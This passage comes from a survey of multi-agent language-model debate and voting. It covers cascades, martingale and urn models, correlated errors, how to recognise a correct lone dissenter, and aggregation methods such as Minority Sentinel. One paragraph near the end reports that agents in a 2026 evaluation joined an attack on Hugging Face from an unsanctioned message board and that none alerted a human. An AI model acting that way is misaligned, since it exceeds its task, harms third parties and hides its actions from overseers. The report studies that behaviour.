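4. Agent 4 can work out that agent 3 would have said yes whatever its own evidence was. It therefore has only the first two answers and its own evidence to go on, and it says yes too. So does every later agent.

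When 25 agents answer in turn, each hearing the earlier answers, all 25 may agree on the evidence of only two. If each agent's own evidence is right 70% of the time, the first two are both right with probability 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.09. If they disagree, their answers cancel out and the third agent starts again. Once a pair agrees, later agents follow it, so the group settles on the wrong answer about 16% of the time (0.09 / 0.58), however many agents join. If the same 25 agents had voted before hearing each other, the majority would have been wrong less than 2% of the time.

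The group in this example fails because agent 3 reports a conclusion and leaves out the evidence against it, even though every agent correctly weighs what it hears. If each agent also reported its own evidence, later agents could notice that the early answers were unusual and correct them.

Without new evidence, more agents can't repair such an error. *Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus* (2026) illustrates this with an experiment in which each agent receives three earlier reports about, for example, the state of a warehouse's deliveries. Each agent is warned that the reports may be stale or wrong, but it can't open the record to check. A program chose the true value at random, so the model's training can't help either. However long the agents spend reconciling the reports, the group gets new information only when someone reads the record.

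Estornell and Liu, in *Multi-LLM Debate* (2024), analyse a related failure in debates where all agents update at once. In their mathematical model, an agent infers an underlying idea from the question and its peers' responses, then answers according to that idea. They prove that as more responses express the same idea, the other responses and the question have less and less influence on the agent's answer. With many copies of one model, a further round becomes very unlikely to change the leading idea. The more agents share a misconception, the less accurate the debate is on average.

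These results arise partly because the model multiplies in one factor per response, as the updating rule does for independent peers. Five copies of one mistake therefore count as five pieces of evidence. A real model might detect the copying and give the copies less weight, though Hu and Qu's results suggest that small models often don't.

### Debate compared with a plain vote

A program could stop a debate after the agents' first, separate answers and take a vote. Choi and colleagues tested whether the later rounds add anything, using groups of five copies of Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B on seven benchmarks. The table shows results for debates in which every agent saw every answer.

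| Model and questions | One agent | Vote, no debate | Vote after 2 rounds | Vote after 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, arithmetic | 81.4% | 99.0% | 76.0% | 67.0% |
| Qwen, grade-school maths | 87.1% | 94.0% | 88.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen, medicine | 78.7% | 79.4% | 80.5% | 80.5% |
| Qwen, common sense | 81.5% | 83.0% | 85.7% | 84.3% |
| Llama, arithmetic | 73.2% | 89.0% | 82.0% | 85.0% |
| Llama, grade-school maths | 73.9% | 87.3% | 79.3% | 78.0% |
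| Llama, medicine | 74.4% | 82.0% | 78.7% | 74.6% |
| Llama, common sense | 67.7% | 78.0% | 72.7% | 70.0% |

Averaged over seven benchmarks, the vote without debate scored 76.9% for Qwen and 72.4% for Llama, while the best debate set-ups scored 73.8% and 69.9%. A sparser network, in which each agent saw only some of its peers, did better than full exchange on some tasks. A central agent that rewrote the answers usually did worse.

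Choi and colleagues explain why debate adds so little by modelling each agent as an urn of balls, with one colour for each possible answer. The agent answers by drawing a ball. After each round, it adds a ball of the matching colour for each answer it has seen, including its own. Suppose an agent has 6 balls for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one, and four peers have the same mix. On average, 3 of the five answers will be right, which gives the agent 9 right balls out of 15, still 60%. In a particular debate, it might see 4 right answers and rise to 67%, or only 2 and fall to 53%.

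A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value, such as a gambler's money in a fair game. If the agents' beliefs are martingales, debate changes them but doesn't make them more accurate on average.

The basic proof requires that an agent's peers, on average, believe in the right answer as strongly as the agent does. In theory, copies of one model meet this condition if they all see each other. Choi and colleagues also extend the result to agents that differ, for which a combined measure of the group's belief stays constant on average.

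The more important assumption is that agents only count answers. In the urn model, a correct argument and a bad one each add one ball, so no agent can be persuaded by a good reason. The theorem therefore describes what happens when agents treat each other's messages as votes, but it doesn't prove that debate can't help. The agents in Du and colleagues' gem-counting example checked each other's steps, which the urn model leaves out.

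Debate can lower the accuracy of a vote even if each agent stays as accurate as before. A vote among five separate answers is more accurate than a single answer because some of the errors cancel out. As the agents adopt each other's answers, fewer errors cancel, and the vote's accuracy moves towards that of a single agent. Llama's accuracy on medicine fell from 82.0% to 74.6%, almost exactly what one agent scored, which fits this explanation well. Qwen's accuracy on arithmetic fell well below the single-agent score, so the agents themselves must have become less accurate. Choi and colleagues describe the agents' average accuracy over the rounds as essentially flat, but it also dropped from 49% to 41% on one set of formal-logic questions.

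They then tried to push the agents' beliefs toward the correct answer. When they kept an agent's answer fixed once it was right, the average for Qwen rose to between 82% and 84%, but this requires the answer key. Two practical versions favoured the majority's answer instead and improved on ordinary debate, though their averages stayed slightly below the plain vote. Both versions strengthen whatever the majority believes, so they don't help when the majority is wrong.

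### Where debate does better

Debate beat the vote in some of these tests, with Qwen scoring about 1 to 3 points higher on medicine and common sense. Choi and colleagues give no margins of error for these debate and voting scores, so gains this small could be chance. When they gave five Qwen agents different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, the best debate scored 84.2% on medicine and the vote 82.4%. On grade-school maths, the same approach did worse than voting. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, scored almost the same with a vote as with the best debate on both tasks they tried.

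Whether debate beats a single agent also depends on how the single agent answers. In *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) ran five published debate methods with four models on nine benchmarks. No method significantly beat a single agent reasoning step by step in more than 14% of its 36 comparisons. But with GPT-4o-mini, the debate methods usually beat an agent that was given only the question. An earlier paper could therefore report a real gain from debate that telling one agent to reason step by step would also have produced.

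Maths was the most favourable area for debate. On the MATH problems, GPT-4o-mini scored 72.9% alone with step-by-step reasoning, 74.0% with a vote over several such attempts, 75.4% with Du and colleagues' debate procedure, and 75.9% with another method, Exchange-of-Thought. Agents can check a line of algebra, which gives a correct solution an advantage that the urn model doesn't allow for. The other clear success was in programming, where AgentVerse scored 85.6% on one set of tasks, against 78.1% for a single agent. But AgentVerse also ran the code and used the results, so its gain may owe more to testing than to discussion.

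Du and colleagues found that debate did better than voting on arithmetic, while Choi and colleagues found the opposite. The two studies used different models and group sizes, so neither result shows which method is better for arithmetic in general.

A vote also can't solve a hidden profile in which no agent starts with the right answer. Discussion did much better than a vote in Pappu and colleagues' mixed teams on Humanity's Last Exam, where one agent was far stronger than the rest. Debate is therefore most useful when agents have different facts or can check what they read. When five copies of a model have the same information and can't verify anything, a vote uses less compute and usually does at least as well.

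### Whether mixing model families helps

Zhang and colleagues suggest that debates disappoint because the agents are usually copies of the same model. They let each agent draw its responses at random from a set of different models, and report that this improved every debate method they tried. The gain could come from less correlated errors, but also from adding a stronger model to the set.

Adding a different but weaker model can lower a group's accuracy even if its errors are independent. Suppose one agent is right on 90% of yes/no questions and two others on 70% each. If all their errors are independent, the majority is right 86.8% of the time, which is worse than the best agent alone. If the two others are right on 80% each, the majority is right 92.8% of the time, which is better than the best agent alone. These numbers are invented, but Wynn and colleagues saw something similar in several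 debates that included the weak Mistral model. Giving the stronger agent's vote more weight could avoid the loss, but someone would have to know which agent was stronger.

A model's developer is a poor predictor of which other models it will disagree with. When Manrique and colleagues grouped 15 models by how often their answers matched, the strongest ones formed a cluster. Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of this similarity is unavoidable because two accurate models must agree on most questions. Overall agreement therefore doesn't show how similar their errors are.

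Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better way to predict which models fail together. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and used two measures of how different each pair of models was. The first compared the meanings of the responses. The second used a compression program, which shortens text by reusing patterns, so one model's text helps shorten another's when the two share patterns. They subtracted the part of this second measure that randomly shuffled versions of the same text could explain.

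They then counted how often each pair gave the same wrong answer on ten separate benchmarks, scored so that 0 is the level expected by chance. The score fell from 0.167 for the pairs most similar by compression to 0.086 for the most different. It hardly changed between the pairs most similar in meaning and the most different (0.141 to 0.139). Compression distance and shared failure had a fairly weak rank correlation of −0.22 after controlling for the models' accuracy and differences in meaning. Tieman and Markou haven't shown that choosing models by compression distance improves a team, and even the most different pairs shared more failures than chance would predict.

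If a developer has questions with known answers from the kind of work the group will do, it's more direct to count how often each pair of models gives the same wrong answer. The result may not carry over to a new kind of question, where both models could be misled by something the test set didn't include.

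## Why a lone correct dissenter is hard to recognise

If four agents give one answer and a fifth gives another, the fifth is usually wrong. Occasionally it is the only one that is right, but the group can't tell this from the votes alone, because the split is four to one in both cases. A group that could spot the correct dissenters would do better than a majority vote.

### The odds that a dissenter is right

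Suppose independent agents, each with accuracy $r$, answer a yes/no question on which yes and no are equally likely beforehand. If $m$ agents say yes and $n$ say no, the probability of those votes is $r^m(1-r)^n$ when the answer is yes and $(1-r)^m r^n$ when it is no. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds in favour of yes:

$$\frac{r^{m}(1-r)^{n}}{(1-r)^{m}r^{n}}=\left(\frac{r}{1-r}\right)^{m-n}.$$

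Only the margin matters, so a vote of 51 to 50 is no stronger evidence than a vote of 2 to 1. With $r=0.7$, each vote in the margin multiplies the odds that the majority is right by 7/3. The minority is right in 30% of two-to-one splits and 7% of four-to-one splits.

Five such agents split four to one on 39% of questions. The dissenter is wrong on 36% of all questions and right on 2.8%. A program that always sided with the lone dissenter would lower the group's accuracy from 84% to 51%. When the agents are more accurate, a lone dissenter is even less likely to be right. If each agent is right 90% of the time, a dissenter facing four others is right in about one of every 730 such splits.

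Shared mistakes make a lone dissenter more likely to be right. In the earlier model where 15% of questions mislead every agent, a lone dissenter among five is right 16% of the time, compared with 6% for independent agents with the same average accuracy. Lone correct dissent is also more common, occurring on 6.7% of questions instead of 2.5%.

About 92% of those correct dissenters appear on the misleading questions, where a lone dissenter is right 98% of the time. A group that knew it was facing a misleading question should therefore follow the dissenter. But in this model a four-to-one split is equally likely on ordinary and misleading questions, so the group can't use the split to tell which kind it is facing. Since most questions are ordinary, the majority is still more likely to be right.

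### What the votes leave out

The case against finding a correct dissenter by voting goes as follows:

1. When agents are usually right about the kind of question they face, the votes alone favour the majority.
2. A correct dissenter, a mistaken one and a saboteur can all cast the same vote.
3. A rule that uses only the votes has to treat identical votes alike, so it follows all of these dissenters or none of them.
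4. A group that wants to follow only the correct one therefore needs some further evidence.

The first premise can fail. On the yes/no questions that Denisov-Blanch and colleagues took from Humanity's Last Exam, individual models were right far less than half the time, and a lone dissenter would often have been a better choice than the majority. But to side with the dissenter for this reason, a group would have to know that someone had picked the questions for their difficulty, and that knowledge is further evidence.

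The second premise is hard to dispute. Pappu and colleagues' teams seem to have diluted an expert's ranking much as they diluted a saboteur's. If the group knows who cast the vote, or how that agent has voted before, it has more evidence than the vote alone.

In a four-to-one split with $r=0.7$, the odds against the dissenter are 12.7 to 1. For the dissenter to become more likely right than wrong, the further evidence must be more than 12.7 times as likely if the dissenter is right as if it is wrong. Suppose the group checks the dissenter's argument, and the check passes every correct argument. If it also passes one wrong argument in ten, a dissenter whose argument passes is only 44% likely to be right. If it passes one wrong argument in twenty, the figure is 61%.

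Even so, the group should not ignore the dissenter. If a wrong answer loses 10 units, a check that settled the question for certain would be worth up to 0.7 units in that split, and up to 1.6 units in the model with misleading questions.

### When good reasons are enough

Agents can exchange reasons as well as votes, so a correct dissenter may be able to persuade its peers by showing them why it is right. Research on human groups supports this for some kinds of problem.

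Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis defined an intellective task as one with "a demonstrably correct answer within a verbal or mathematical conceptual system". *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014) explains that groups on such tasks are best described by "truth wins", meaning that the group adopts the right answer even if only one member defends it. In one experiment the paper cites, 70% to 80% of people solved a well-known logic problem after discussing it in small groups, compared with 10% to 20% working alone.

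Trouche and colleagues tested whether the arguments themselves could do this. They gave 42 students three short problems with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents. After answering, each student read a short printed argument by an earlier participant. Students who had answered wrongly and then read a correct argument switched in 45% of cases. No student who had answered correctly switched after reading a wrong argument.

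In later experiments, a member with the right answer nearly always convinced the group, even when someone else was more confident. Many participants then solved new problems of the same type on their own, so they had probably understood the argument and not just deferred to the person making it.

Trouche and colleagues deliberately chose problems where arguments should matter most, and even there a single correct argument failed more than half the time. They also describe less encouraging studies by others. In one, pairs worked on easy maths problems, and when the more confident partner was wrong, 7 of 12 pairs adopted the wrong answer. In another, people who alone had the right answer sometimes kept it to themselves because they weren't very confident.

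Laughlin and Ellis pointed out that a member with the correct answer needs enough ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it to the others. A lucky guesser lacks the ability, because they have no understanding to pass on. Other members may lack the motivation. Nate Meikle, who studies teams in business, told Niccum (2022) that he might want the right answer but want to please his boss more.

Groups usually need two correct members before they accept an answer, a pattern called "truth-supported wins", according to the University of Oregon course notes *Group Problem Solving*. The exception is insight problems, where the answer is obvious once someone has pointed it out.

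In *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead (1991) compared how well groups of four and four people working separately could infer a rule from examples. The groups matched the best individuals at rejecting implausible rules, but only the second-best at finding correct ones. This is probably because one counterexample can refute a rule, while examples that fit a rule never quite prove it. A lone member with the right rule may therefore be unable to prove it to the rest of the group.

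### A proof and an obscure fact

Suppose four agents say that 8,051 is prime and a fifth says it equals 83 × 97. The others can do the multiplication and see that the fifth is right. A prime has no such factorisation, so the result settles the question however many agents voted the other way. They don't have to trust the dissenter or be able to find the factors themselves.

Suppose four agents say that a minor botanist was born in 1834 and a fifth says 1843. The fifth may have read the correct date, but it can only say that it remembers it, and perhaps name a book. A mistaken agent could write the same message and invent the book. Unless someone can look up the date, the dissenter's reasons hardly change the odds that it is right. Hussain and Nielbo likewise found that reasoning helped mainly where models could derive the answer.

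Many real disputes fall in between. A long argument about a software bug may be correct and still contain a step the other agents can't assess. Whether the argument counts as a demonstration then depends as much on the agents reading it as on the agent that wrote it.

A dissenter with no proof can still persist, and Serge Moscovici, Elisabeth Lage and Martine Naffrechoux showed in 1969 that persistence can give a minority influence. In groups of six, two people working for the experimenters called blue slides green. The other four said green in about 8% of their answers when the two did so every time, and in about 1% when the two were inconsistent.

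But the slides were blue, so the persistent minority was spreading an error. Persistence helps a group recognise the truth only if correct dissenters persist more often than mistaken ones. A model may also keep its answer for reasons unrelated to the question. In Ni and Zou's experiment, Qwen3.5-4B did so mostly because it could see its earlier answer.

### Five kinds of evidence about whom to believe

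An agent that can't check an argument might still be able to judge who is more likely to be right. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a novice who hears two experts disagree and can't settle the question independently. The novice might use five kinds of evidence:

- the experts' arguments
- how many other experts agree with each
- assessments of the experts by third parties, including their credentials
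- their interests and biases
- their past record.

Goldman distinguishes two ways to learn from experts' arguments. A listener who can verify the premises and see that they support the conclusion has a direct reason to believe it. A listener who can't may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, and infer that the first knows more.

The second way resembles Lackey's advice to see which expert explains the matter better. It has the same weakness with language models, which can defend a wrong answer fluently. Goldman himself warns that quick, smooth answers may reflect debating skill rather than knowledge.

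**Numbers.** Goldman uses Bayes' theorem to show when a second supporter adds anything. Let $X$ and $Y$ stand for two experts each endorsing a claim $H$. Together they change the odds on $H$ by

$$\frac{P(X\mid H)}{P(X\mid \text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(Y\mid X,H)}{P(Y\mid X,\text{not }H)}.$$

If $Y$ always agrees with $X$, as a guru's follower would, the second fraction is 1 and $Y$'s agreement adds no evidence. The same is true if $Y$ agrees with $X$ 80% of the time whether $X$ is right or wrong. $Y$'s agreement is evidence only if $Y$ is more likely to agree when $X$ is right than when $X$ is wrong, either because $Y$ reached its view separately or because it examined $X$'s reasons critically.

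This can greatly change how likely a dissenter is to be right. Take the four-to-one split with $r=0.7$, but suppose three of the majority copied the fourth. The vote is then effectively one against one, and the dissenter is right half the time. If the three instead checked the fourth's answer, and would endorse 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, each endorsement multiplies the odds that the majority is right by 1.5. The dissenter is then right 23% of the time.

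An agent can use this evidence if the log records who answered first, who read whose answer and which sources each agent opened. It is harder for the agent to tell whether its peers share a misconception from training. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that we may treat experts' opinions as independent unless we have evidence to the contrary. Goldman replied that independence is a poor default because people in one field often learn from the same third parties. His reply seems even stronger for models, since Kim and colleagues found that they often choose the same wrong option.

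**Assessments and credentials.** A model's nearest equivalents to credentials are its benchmark scores and another model's assessment of its work. Both can be informative, but a benchmark score is an average over many questions, so it can't show whether a particular answer is right, and the other model may make the same mistake as the majority. A prompt that calls an agent an expert isn't a credential, since anyone can write it without testing the agent.

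**Interests and biases.** Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A listener who knows who funded a study can take that into account. Agents that share a goal have less reason to slant their reports. But an agent may be a poor judge of its own work, so a coding agent's claim that its program works may deserve less weight than a reviewer's. Goldman thinks novices have the most trouble detecting a bias shared by a whole field. A bias shared by all the models in a group is just as hard for those models to detect.

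Goldman thinks an expert's **past record** may be the novice's best evidence. A novice can't check an eclipse prediction when it is made, but on the day anyone outside can see whether it was right. Similarly, an agent that couldn't judge a peer's code can later see whether the code ran.

A dissenter with a good record may still be less credible than its peers combined. Against four independent peers who are each right 70% of the time, a lone dissenter should be believed only if its own accuracy is above 97%. If the four peers are copies that always agree, the dissenter's accuracy only needs to be above 70%.

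Some philosophers doubt this approach can work. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* distinguishes assessing the disputed question yourself from assessing how reliable the disagreeing people are, and argues for abandoning Goldman's novice/expert problem. An AI agent doesn't always have to choose whom to trust, because it may be able to run the code or search for the fact.

Many agents have answers of their own and can judge a peer by whether it agrees with them, which Goldman, following the philosopher Philip Kitcher, calls direct calibration. This works well when the judge is usually right, but it fails for a lone correct dissenter because every other member has a wrong answer and will count the disagreement against the dissenter. Asking the other members whom to trust can then just reproduce the vote.

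### Debating puzzles that agents can check

Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, tested agents on logic puzzles, where good reasons should have the best chance of persuading others. In these puzzles, knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and spies may do either. The agents have to work out every player's role from the players' statements.

In one puzzle, Violet says that Rachel is telling the truth, so either both are telling the truth or both are lying. Olivia says that exactly one of those two is telling the truth, so she must be lying. An agent that notices this can explain it in two sentences.

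Most teams had three agents, often running different models. Each agent first assigned a role to every player. The team then went through the players one at a time. Agents read each other's positions and reasons, said whom they agreed with, and could revise their answers. At the end they voted on each player's role, and a stronger model broke ties.

Agents that began a round in a correct majority ended it with the right answer more than 97% of the time. Those that began in a wrong majority usually stayed wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash ended with the right answer in 34.4% of these cases and GPT-5 mini in 30.0%. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in only 3.6% of cases in one of its teams. Agents in the minority were more likely to keep a right answer than to correct a wrong one.

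Wu and colleagues attribute the poor recovery to majority pressure. That may be part of the reason, but a question that misleads two agents is also likely to be hard. In some of these cases the third agent was wrong too, so there was no correct dissenter to follow. The experiment also had no condition in which agents reconsidered alone.

The debates helped a great deal overall. The table shows the share of puzzles on which the team's vote got every role right, and the average share on which a single agent did. The last column is a minimum calculated from those figures.

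| Players in the puzzle | Team's vote, before → after debate | Average agent | One agent had the full solution but the team didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17.3 → 69.3% | 35.3 → 77.1% | at least 54 → 23% |
| 6 | 6.0 → 46.7% | 27.1 → 55.6% | at least 63 → 27% |
| 8 | 3.3 → 36.0% | 22.7 → 44.9% | at least 58 → 27% |

The minimum follows because two agents with complete solutions would win every vote. Before debate, the vote succeeded on 17.3% of the four-player puzzles, so at most that share had two or more correct agents. Individual agents averaged 35.3%, or 1.06 correct agents per puzzle in a team of three. If all three were right every time the vote succeeded, those puzzles would account for only 0.52 of the 1.06. The remaining 0.54 must come from puzzles where exactly one agent had the solution and the team's answer was wrong.

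A lone correct agent was very common at the start, and the others often adopted its solution during debate. But after debate the team still missed at least 23% of four-player puzzles that one of its members had solved. Those puzzles made up at least three-quarters of the ones the team got wrong. The other two agents didn't always share the same complete wrong answer in these cases, because the team's answer was wrong if even one role was wrong.

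The instructions may have made dissenting harder. When agents debated one player's role, the prompt told them not to consider the other players' roles, although the roles depend on each other. An agent that followed this strictly couldn't use many of the best arguments. The prompt also listed the majority's answer from earlier rounds as the "consensus".

To find out whether agents followed the better argument, Wu and colleagues had another model, DeepSeek-R1, rate each agent's reasons for agreeing or disagreeing from 1 to 4. Agents that followed well-rated reasons ended with the right answer over 90% of the time, compared with a rate generally below 55% for agents that didn't.

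This is weaker evidence than it seems that good arguments persuade agents. DeepSeek-R1 had the correct solution when it rated the reasons, and it was instructed to give the top rating only when the agent also made the right decision. Highly rated reasons would therefore correlate with right answers to some extent, no matter what had persuaded the agent.

In eight-player puzzles, agents that received good reasoning from GPT-5 mini ended up right 80% of the time, compared with 93% for agents that received it from the weaker GPT-4.1 mini. Wu and colleagues suggest that weaker agents can't recognise a strong agent's good reasoning. But the two models were in different teams, and GPT-4.1 mini's teammates included Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the better models at escaping a wrong majority, so the teammates' ability could explain much of the difference.

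Letting agents see each other's confidence scores had no significant effect on final accuracy. An agent with a sound argument seems to need peers that can follow the argument, and telling them how confident it is doesn't make up for their inability to do so.

### Objecting to what the group is doing

An agent can also accept the group's facts but object to its plan. Suppose five agents agree there is a 95% chance that a backup exists. Four want to delete the old database, and the fifth says they shouldn't without asking its owner. The fifth already agrees that the backup probably exists, so showing that it does doesn't answer the objection.

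The odds from votes describe how likely several agents are to be right about a fact. They don't apply when four agents want to delete a database, because the agents can't give themselves permission by agreeing. Whether they have permission is a factual question, but they should answer it by reading the instructions or asking the owner. One objection may be reason enough to pause, because the group can usually delete the database later but can't undo the deletion.

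In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on an unsanctioned message board during the attack joined in, though many recognised that it was outside their task. One agent declined entirely. Another limited what it did on ethical grounds but continued, and the investigators found none that alerted a human. They relied heavily on AI analysis that they describe as often unreliable, so they may have missed other refusals. One agent dropped a plan to email a dataset's owner after another vetoed it as social engineering, but it had asked for consent before acting, which most dissenters can't count on. Cotra said on the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm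 that hacked Hugging Face* that agents mostly obeyed each other's vetoes and holds, but she was talking about coordination in general.

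## Methods for finding a correct minority

A group needs evidence beyond the votes themselves to follow a correct dissenter without also following mistaken ones. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues, 2026) shows this for a case where people label items yes or no and all make independent mistakes at the same rate. If each person is wrong 20% of the time, no way of combining the labels beats a simple majority, as long as yes is the true label for between 20% and 80% of the items.

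Researchers have tried several kinds of extra evidence, including a dissenter's past record, agents' predictions of each other's answers, their behaviour during the debate, and assessments of their reasoning. A check outside the group can settle some disputes directly.

### The surprisingly popular answer

People who hold a correct minority view often know that most others will disagree with them. The surprisingly popular rule, which Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed in 2017, relies on this. Each person answers the question and also predicts how others will answer. The rule chooses the answer that gets more votes than people predicted, even if it isn't the most common one.

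The best-known example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but many people say yes because Philadelphia is large and famous. Someone who knows the capital is Harrisburg can guess that others will make this mistake, while someone who says yes has little reason to expect much disagreement.

A hypothetical example shows why the rule works. Suppose 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 65% would say yes if it weren't. Suppose also that everyone knows these two figures and initially thinks both cases are equally likely. By Bayes' theorem, a person whose information points to yes should predict that about 80% will say yes, and a person whose information points to no should predict about 71%.

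Philadelphia isn't the capital, so 65% of people vote yes, but the average prediction was that 76% would. "No" gets 35% of the votes when people expected 24%, so the method picks "no". If Philadelphia were the capital, 90% would vote yes against an average prediction of 79%, and the method would pick "yes". Every prediction is a mixture of 65% and 90%, so it falls between them, and the true answer always gets a larger share of the vote than predicted.

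The rule needs a large group whose members report honestly and have a similar, accurate idea of how the votes would fall in each case. With few agents, it can choose the wrong answer even on easy questions. Suppose five agents all expect 95% agreement on the right answer and one of them makes a mistake. The wrong answer gets 20% of the votes when the agents expected 5%, so the rule chooses it, even though the mistaken agent persuaded none of the others.

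### An inverse rule for language models

Ai, Pan and colleagues found in *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) that the surprisingly popular rule did worse than a majority vote with language models. They attribute this to models being generally capable and lacking the strong shared biases that the rule corrects in people.

The way they adapted the rule may also explain the result. They shuffled the answer options and counted, over many questions, how often one model chose an option when another did, rather than asking models to predict each other's answers. This takes no answer key, but it gives an average over all the questions. The dissenters in the Philadelphia example know that this particular question will mislead people, and an average can't capture that. The adapted rule only gives less weight to agreement between models that usually agree. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether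 a model could predict its peers' mistakes if asked.

Ai and colleagues propose an inverse rule that takes the answers each model did not give and uses them to predict what the other models would say. An answer then gets more credit when two models that usually agree both choose it.

In the paper's example, four models answer yes/no questions. Two are always right and two guess. When the two accurate models say yes and the other two say no, a majority vote is tied. The original rule discounts the accurate pair's agreement because that agreement is expected, so it picks no. The inverse rule picks yes. Across all possible splits, the inverse rule is always right, a majority vote is right 7/8 of the time, and the original rule 3/4 of the time.

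However, the inverse rule cannot distinguish accuracy from copying. If the first two models were copies that always made the same random guess, the pattern of agreement would be identical, and the rule would still favor their answer.

Ai and colleagues prove that the right answer has a larger average lead under the inverse rule than under a majority vote, and a larger one under a majority vote than under the original rule. The proof assumes that:

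- the models' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed
- each model does at least as well as guessing
- the order of the options doesn't affect a model's choice
- there are enough questions to measure agreement accurately.

They also extend the theory to cases without independence. But a larger average lead doesn't always mean more right answers. For five models that are each right on 70% of yes/no questions, the theorem's formula gives the inverse rule an extra lead of 0.16 votes, yet the rule picks the same answer as a majority vote every time.

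When the models' accuracies are known and their errors are independent, the best rule is a weighted vote. On a question with $K$ options, a model of accuracy $x$ should get the weight

$$w=\ln\frac{(K-1)\,x}{1-x}.$$

This is the earlier updating rule, written with addition instead of multiplication. Ai and colleagues estimated the accuracies from how often the models agree, and tested the resulting method on four models, including GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-14B. The task in UltraFeedback is to predict which of two responses people prefer, and in ARMMAN it is to predict which women will drop out of a telephone health programme.

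| Questions | Majority vote | Inverse rule | Weighted vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 72.2% | 73.3% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| MMLU | 89.3% | 90.0% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| ARMMAN | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

The improvements are small but fairly consistent. Across 16 combinations of models and three sets of questions, the inverse rule beat a majority vote about 96% of the time. On 13,886 MMLU questions where at least two of the four models chose the same wrong option, a majority vote scored 17.2%, the inverse rule 18.7% and the weighted vote 24.8%. On these questions the right answer could get at most two votes, so much of the gain probably came from breaking ties.

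A lone dissenter would still nearly always be outvoted. GPT-4o was right on 91% of the MMLU questions and Qwen on 89%, which gives them weights of 3.41 and 3.19. If Qwen and a third model agreed on an answer that differed from GPT-4o's, they would outvote GPT-4o as long as the third model's accuracy was above about 30%.

The method needs no answer key, so it can be applied to a new subject once the models have answered enough questions in it. It also worked with eight models, scoring 88.6% on MMLU with one version of the weights, against 87.2% for a majority vote. It doesn't use the models' arguments, so a dissenter's reasoning can't change the result, whether it is persuasive but wrong or a perfect proof.

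### Minority Sentinel

The way agents argue may help show which of them is right. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) ran debates among GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,754 questions from six benchmarks. The agents first answered alone. In each of two later rounds, they read each other's responses, revised their own, and said whether they had changed position and why.

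The final answers split two to one on 686 questions, and the minority was right on 175 of them, or 25.5%. A majority vote scored 74.3% overall. A group that always recognised a correct minority would have scored 84.3%.

Minority Sentinel is a program that decides when to reverse the vote. It describes each debate with 22 numbers:

- Ten describe how the agents argued, such as how often they changed position, whether the minority kept its answer throughout, how often each side brought in new arguments, and how many endorsements each side got.
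- Four describe the votes, such as how many agents changed their answer. Two of these, the final margin and the number of different final answers, can't help because they are the same in every two-to-one split.
- Eight come from GPT-4o, which reads the debate without the answer key. It scores each side's reasoning from 1 to 5, notes whether the minority found a logical error, and counts agents that switched without a substantive reason.

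A standard machine-learning method called LightGBM then combines these numbers. It builds many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and estimates the probability that the minority is right. If the probability is above a threshold, the program reverses the vote.

| Questions | Two-to-one splits | Minority right | Right reversals | Wrong reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
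| ARC-Challenge (science) | 33 | 14 | 5 | 0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 115 | 54 | 3 | 2 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 76 | 16 | 11 | 0 |
| MMLU-STEM | 236 | 49 | 16 | 7 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 76 | 21 | 3 | 0 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 150 | 21 | 1 | 0 |
| All | 686 | 175 | 39 | 9 |

The program reversed 48 votes and was right in 39 of those cases, a precision of 81.2%. The net gain of 30 questions, or 1.71 percentage points, raised the group's accuracy to about 76%. It left 136 correct minorities outvoted.

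He, Qiao and colleagues treat the majority as right in all 511 of the other splits, but both sides were probably wrong in some of them. If the majority had been right in all 511, the answers to the remaining 1,068 questions, where the agents mostly agreed, would have been right only 74% of the time, no more often than the majority in a split. Reversing the vote when both sides are wrong does no harm, so the true gain could be slightly larger.

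### How far the result carries over

Several choices probably make the gain look larger than it would be on new questions. The classifier never trained on the question it was judging, but He, Qiao and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each benchmark, from 0.60 for GSM8K to 0.94 for WinoGrande, using the same predictions they then scored. With one threshold for all benchmarks, the best possible gain was 1.08 points, and finding that threshold also required the answers. The researchers acknowledge the risk of overfitting, especially on ARC-Challenge with its 33 splits.

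They also repeated the training with 20 random seeds and found a gain every time, 1.65 points on average. The result therefore doesn't depend on chance in the training, but every run used the same debates.

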